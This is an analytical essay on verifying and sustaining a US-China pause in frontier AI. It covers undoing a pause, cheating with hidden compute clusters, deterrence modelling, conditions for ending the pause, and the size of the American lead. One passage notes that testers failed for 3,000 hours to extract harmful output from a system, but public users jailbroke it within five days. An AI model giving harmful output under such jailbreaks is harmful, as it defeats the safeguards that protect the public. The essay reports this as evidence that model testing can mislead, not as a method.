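A rival can see a released model the day it comes out and test it, so governments don't have to rely on the developer's claims about how good it is. In July 2026 the British and American government AI institutes published test results on the cyber capabilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3 (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models, as Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found in private tests that DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than DeepSeek's own report suggested, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

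A developer's pledge not to release new models would be easy to check but would leave most of the danger in place. The developer could keep training, use an unreleased model to build the next one, and quietly give models to a few customers or to its country's army.

### Why an AI pause comes undone quickly

The 1991 cuts became hard to reverse once technicians had taken the warheads apart, but developers can resume a paused training run within days. They save copies of the model throughout training, so they can restart from the latest one as soon as the chips are free.

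Promising to delete a model would not make the pause more durable. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training leaves copies on many machines, and a developer could keep one far more easily than a thief could steal one. Barnett calls verifying that weights have been deleted an unsolved problem. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. A government that waits until a dangerous model exists therefore has to monitor small clusters as well as large ones, which makes a halt before training much more useful than one afterward.

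Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and judges how hard each would be to reverse. He counts only four as reversible: companies gaining political influence, states refusing verification, weak enforcement, and owners tampering with the monitoring of their chips. He judges five almost impossible to undo, including better algorithms and the training or release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Losing track of chips already sold falls in between. If he is right, a government can safely put off some of the diplomacy but not the chip records, because it can repair a broken negotiation more easily than it can find a million scattered chips. He says nobody can yet measure where the point of no return lies.

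Data-center growth would restart more slowly than other paused work. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest build to date took about four months, and that the fastest planned build of a one-gigawatt site would take 12. A government that resumed building would therefore need months to gain much from it. But chip factories would keep running during the halt, and owners could put the new chips in existing buildings.

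### The shrinking warning time

Suppose that a hidden cluster would need 12 months to finish a forbidden training run on the day a pause begins. The run takes a fixed amount of calculation and the cluster's compute doubles every year. A cheat who starts *t* years into the pause then needs

12 / 2^*t* months,

which is 6 months after one year and 3 months after two. If the other side needs six months to notice and respond, it has six months to spare at the start and none after a year. After two years it responds three months too late. The cheat gains this time while both countries keep the pause honestly, because nobody has to train anything for the cluster to grow.

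The example leaves out better algorithms. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If algorithms kept improving during the pause at the slowest of those rates, then after two years the hidden run would take 12 / (4 × 9) months, or about ten days.

Gan reaches a similar result with a follower that copies from a halted leader. In his model, compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research, so the pace doubles every year, as the cluster does in the example.

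| Time into the pause | Hidden cluster in the example | Gan's follower | Gan's follower if it learned nothing from the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 months | 12 months | 6.0 months |
| 1 year | 6 months | 8.6 months | 3.3 months |
| 2 years | 3 months | 5.7 months | 1.7 months |

The middle column falls more slowly because that follower at first progresses mostly by copying, which extra chips do not speed up. The last column assumes a follower with enough research capacity to keep pace without copying.

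Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter a cheat. In his main example a country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a secret advance that nobody answers, and 1.0 from an open race, which is also what a cheat gets if the other side catches it in time and restarts. If *q* is the probability of getting caught, cheating stops paying when

2.5 = 1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*),

which gives *q* = 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 percent. That is an encouragingly low figure, but it only removes the incentive to cheat. A government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time, and a cautious rival would want better odds.

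Keeping *q* at 32 percent takes more monitoring as the time in which a finding is still useful gets shorter. Once that time falls below about 6.9 months, the monitoring costs more than either country gains from the pause, so cooperation ends after some 19 months. Cooperation lasts only about 11 months if restarting takes two months after the alarm, or if compute doubles every three months instead of six. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, the pause becomes worth more to them and lasts more than 25 months.

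Gan assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm. A bigger weakness is that he treats being overtaken as decisive. In his model, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader still reaches the highest level of ability first, even if it waits the full three years to restart. The shrinking time therefore matters only if a country could do something important with a temporary lead, such as cripple its rival with a cyberattack.

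Gan also tries the much higher risks in a scenario from the AI Futures Project, where a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Restarting is then so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. The threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement can last only until about the tenth month. Schelling thought the expectation of resumed testing had held the nuclear moratorium together. An AI pause loses that support if both sides are more afraid of racing than of each other.

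### When a pause should end

Finke asks how governments that had agreed to limit AI would decide to relax the limit. None of the treaties he surveys, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate, includes conditions under which its work would be finished. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied state may leave. An AI agreement needs conditions for ending the limit, because its members would be giving up large benefits and would want to know when they could have them. Members might also sign for different reasons. If one government feared a loss of control and another feared mass unemployment, they would disagree about when the danger had passed.

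Finke wants a condition for lifting the limit that tracks the real risk, can be verified by all sides, gives states some freedom to leave, and has worked before. Few conditions meet all of these. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it doesn't track the risk, and companies would spend the time preparing for the limit to expire. A period without AI accidents is easy to check, but somebody who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident.

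Tests of the models themselves can also mislead. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for 3,000 hours without any of them getting harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organization would write the conditions for raising the compute limit. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the term by two years or end the agreement. A state could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is short for a treaty.

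The danger Finke has in mind is a country outside the agreement that buys chips and starts to build. The notice period fits that danger because building takes at least four months. It offers little protection against a member that already has the chips. In the example above, after a two-year pause, a cheat could finish its run in three months, before an honest member's notice had expired.

### The American lead and the price of going first

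How much the United States or China would lose by pausing depends partly on how far apart their models are. According to Tom's Hardware, in late November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led a widely used index of model ability with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Points do not convert directly into time, but Epoch put another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap may grow to nine months as Washington tightens its rules on chip rental and American companies get better at blocking distillation.

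Older measurements are close to this. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models suggests a smaller lead. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months.

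Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports an even smaller gap, based on Bloomberg Intelligence's comparison of LiveBench scores, 81.1 for DeepSeek and 83.4 for Anthropic. The score gap is probably a misleading measure of how far behind DeepSeek is in time. Strong models get similar scores on a test that they mostly pass, and the gap was far wider on Kimi K3's cyberattack tests. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 was third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). These figures all describe released models, but a pause would mostly concern models that nobody outside the company has seen.

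Seven months is a reasonable central estimate of the lead, with a plausible range of four to nine. In Gan's model, a leader that halts stays ahead for about twice as long as its lead. Suppose *c*, the loss from a three-month halt that China ignores, rises with the share of that period the halt takes up. If *c* is half of *b* at a lead of seven months, the first mover's rule *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*) gives the following thresholds for *p*.

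| American lead | Time before a halted leader is caught | Share used by a three-month halt | Chance of a match needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 38% | 47% |
| 7 months | 14 months | 21% | 33% |
| 9 months | 18 months | 17% | 28% |

The choice of one half is arbitrary, so only the direction and rough size of the change are meaningful. If China's models are falling further behind, Washington would now lose less by going first.

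China is in a weaker position, because if it halted alone, the United States would pull further ahead. China could regain some of that ground after restarting, since a follower has more to copy when the leader is further ahead. But American measures against distillation are meant to prevent this, and they lower *c* for the United States and raise it for China.

A matched pause would also keep China in second place at a time when it is unusually far behind. Gan finds that if the leader expects to win 55 percent of the control at stake in a race, rather than half, the follower gains less from cooperating and the agreement lasts about 11 months instead of 19. So with a wider lead, the United States gives up less by offering a pause, but China is less likely to match it.

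An agreement would also be hard to reach if the lead were narrow. In Gan's example, a follower that had half the leader's compute and copied nothing would have to be at least 7.3 months behind for an agreement to be possible. With a shorter gap, it could catch up before monitoring could help.

### Which pledges could do without inspectors

| Pledge | What a rival could see | Time to undo | Could it hold without inspectors? |
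|---|---|---|---|
| No new models released | Any public release, at once | Hours | Yes, but not for private use |
| No new data centers | Months of construction at sites above about 10 megawatts | About 4 to 12 months | Mostly, though not for new chips in old buildings |
| No training runs above a limit | Large secret sites, but not what known sites are computing | Days | Only against large secret sites, and only with a high limit |
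| No automated AI research | Almost nothing | Hours to days | No |

The last two pledges would do the most to slow frontier AI, and checking them would require someone inside the companies. The evaluators now working at Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to confirm that a training run had stopped, but Beijing would have to trust American nonprofits, and Chinese companies would have to admit evaluators whom Washington trusted. Barnett also recommends building location reporting into new chips and renting out computing power instead of selling chips to many small buyers, so that the hardware stays in a few large sites. The Commerce Department's November rule works against renting to Chinese companies. A Chinese company that cannot rent American chips has more reason to buy smuggled ones or Huawei's, which are harder for Washington to count.

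A freeze on data centers looks like the most useful pledge a government could make without inspectors. It would not stop any training runs, and it would be very expensive for companies that have borrowed to build. But the warning time shrinks during a pause because compute keeps growing. If the hidden cluster in the example stopped growing, and research on better algorithms stopped too, the warning time would still be 12 months after two years. To stop that growth, the freeze would have to cover chip deliveries as well as buildings, and satellites cannot show deliveries.
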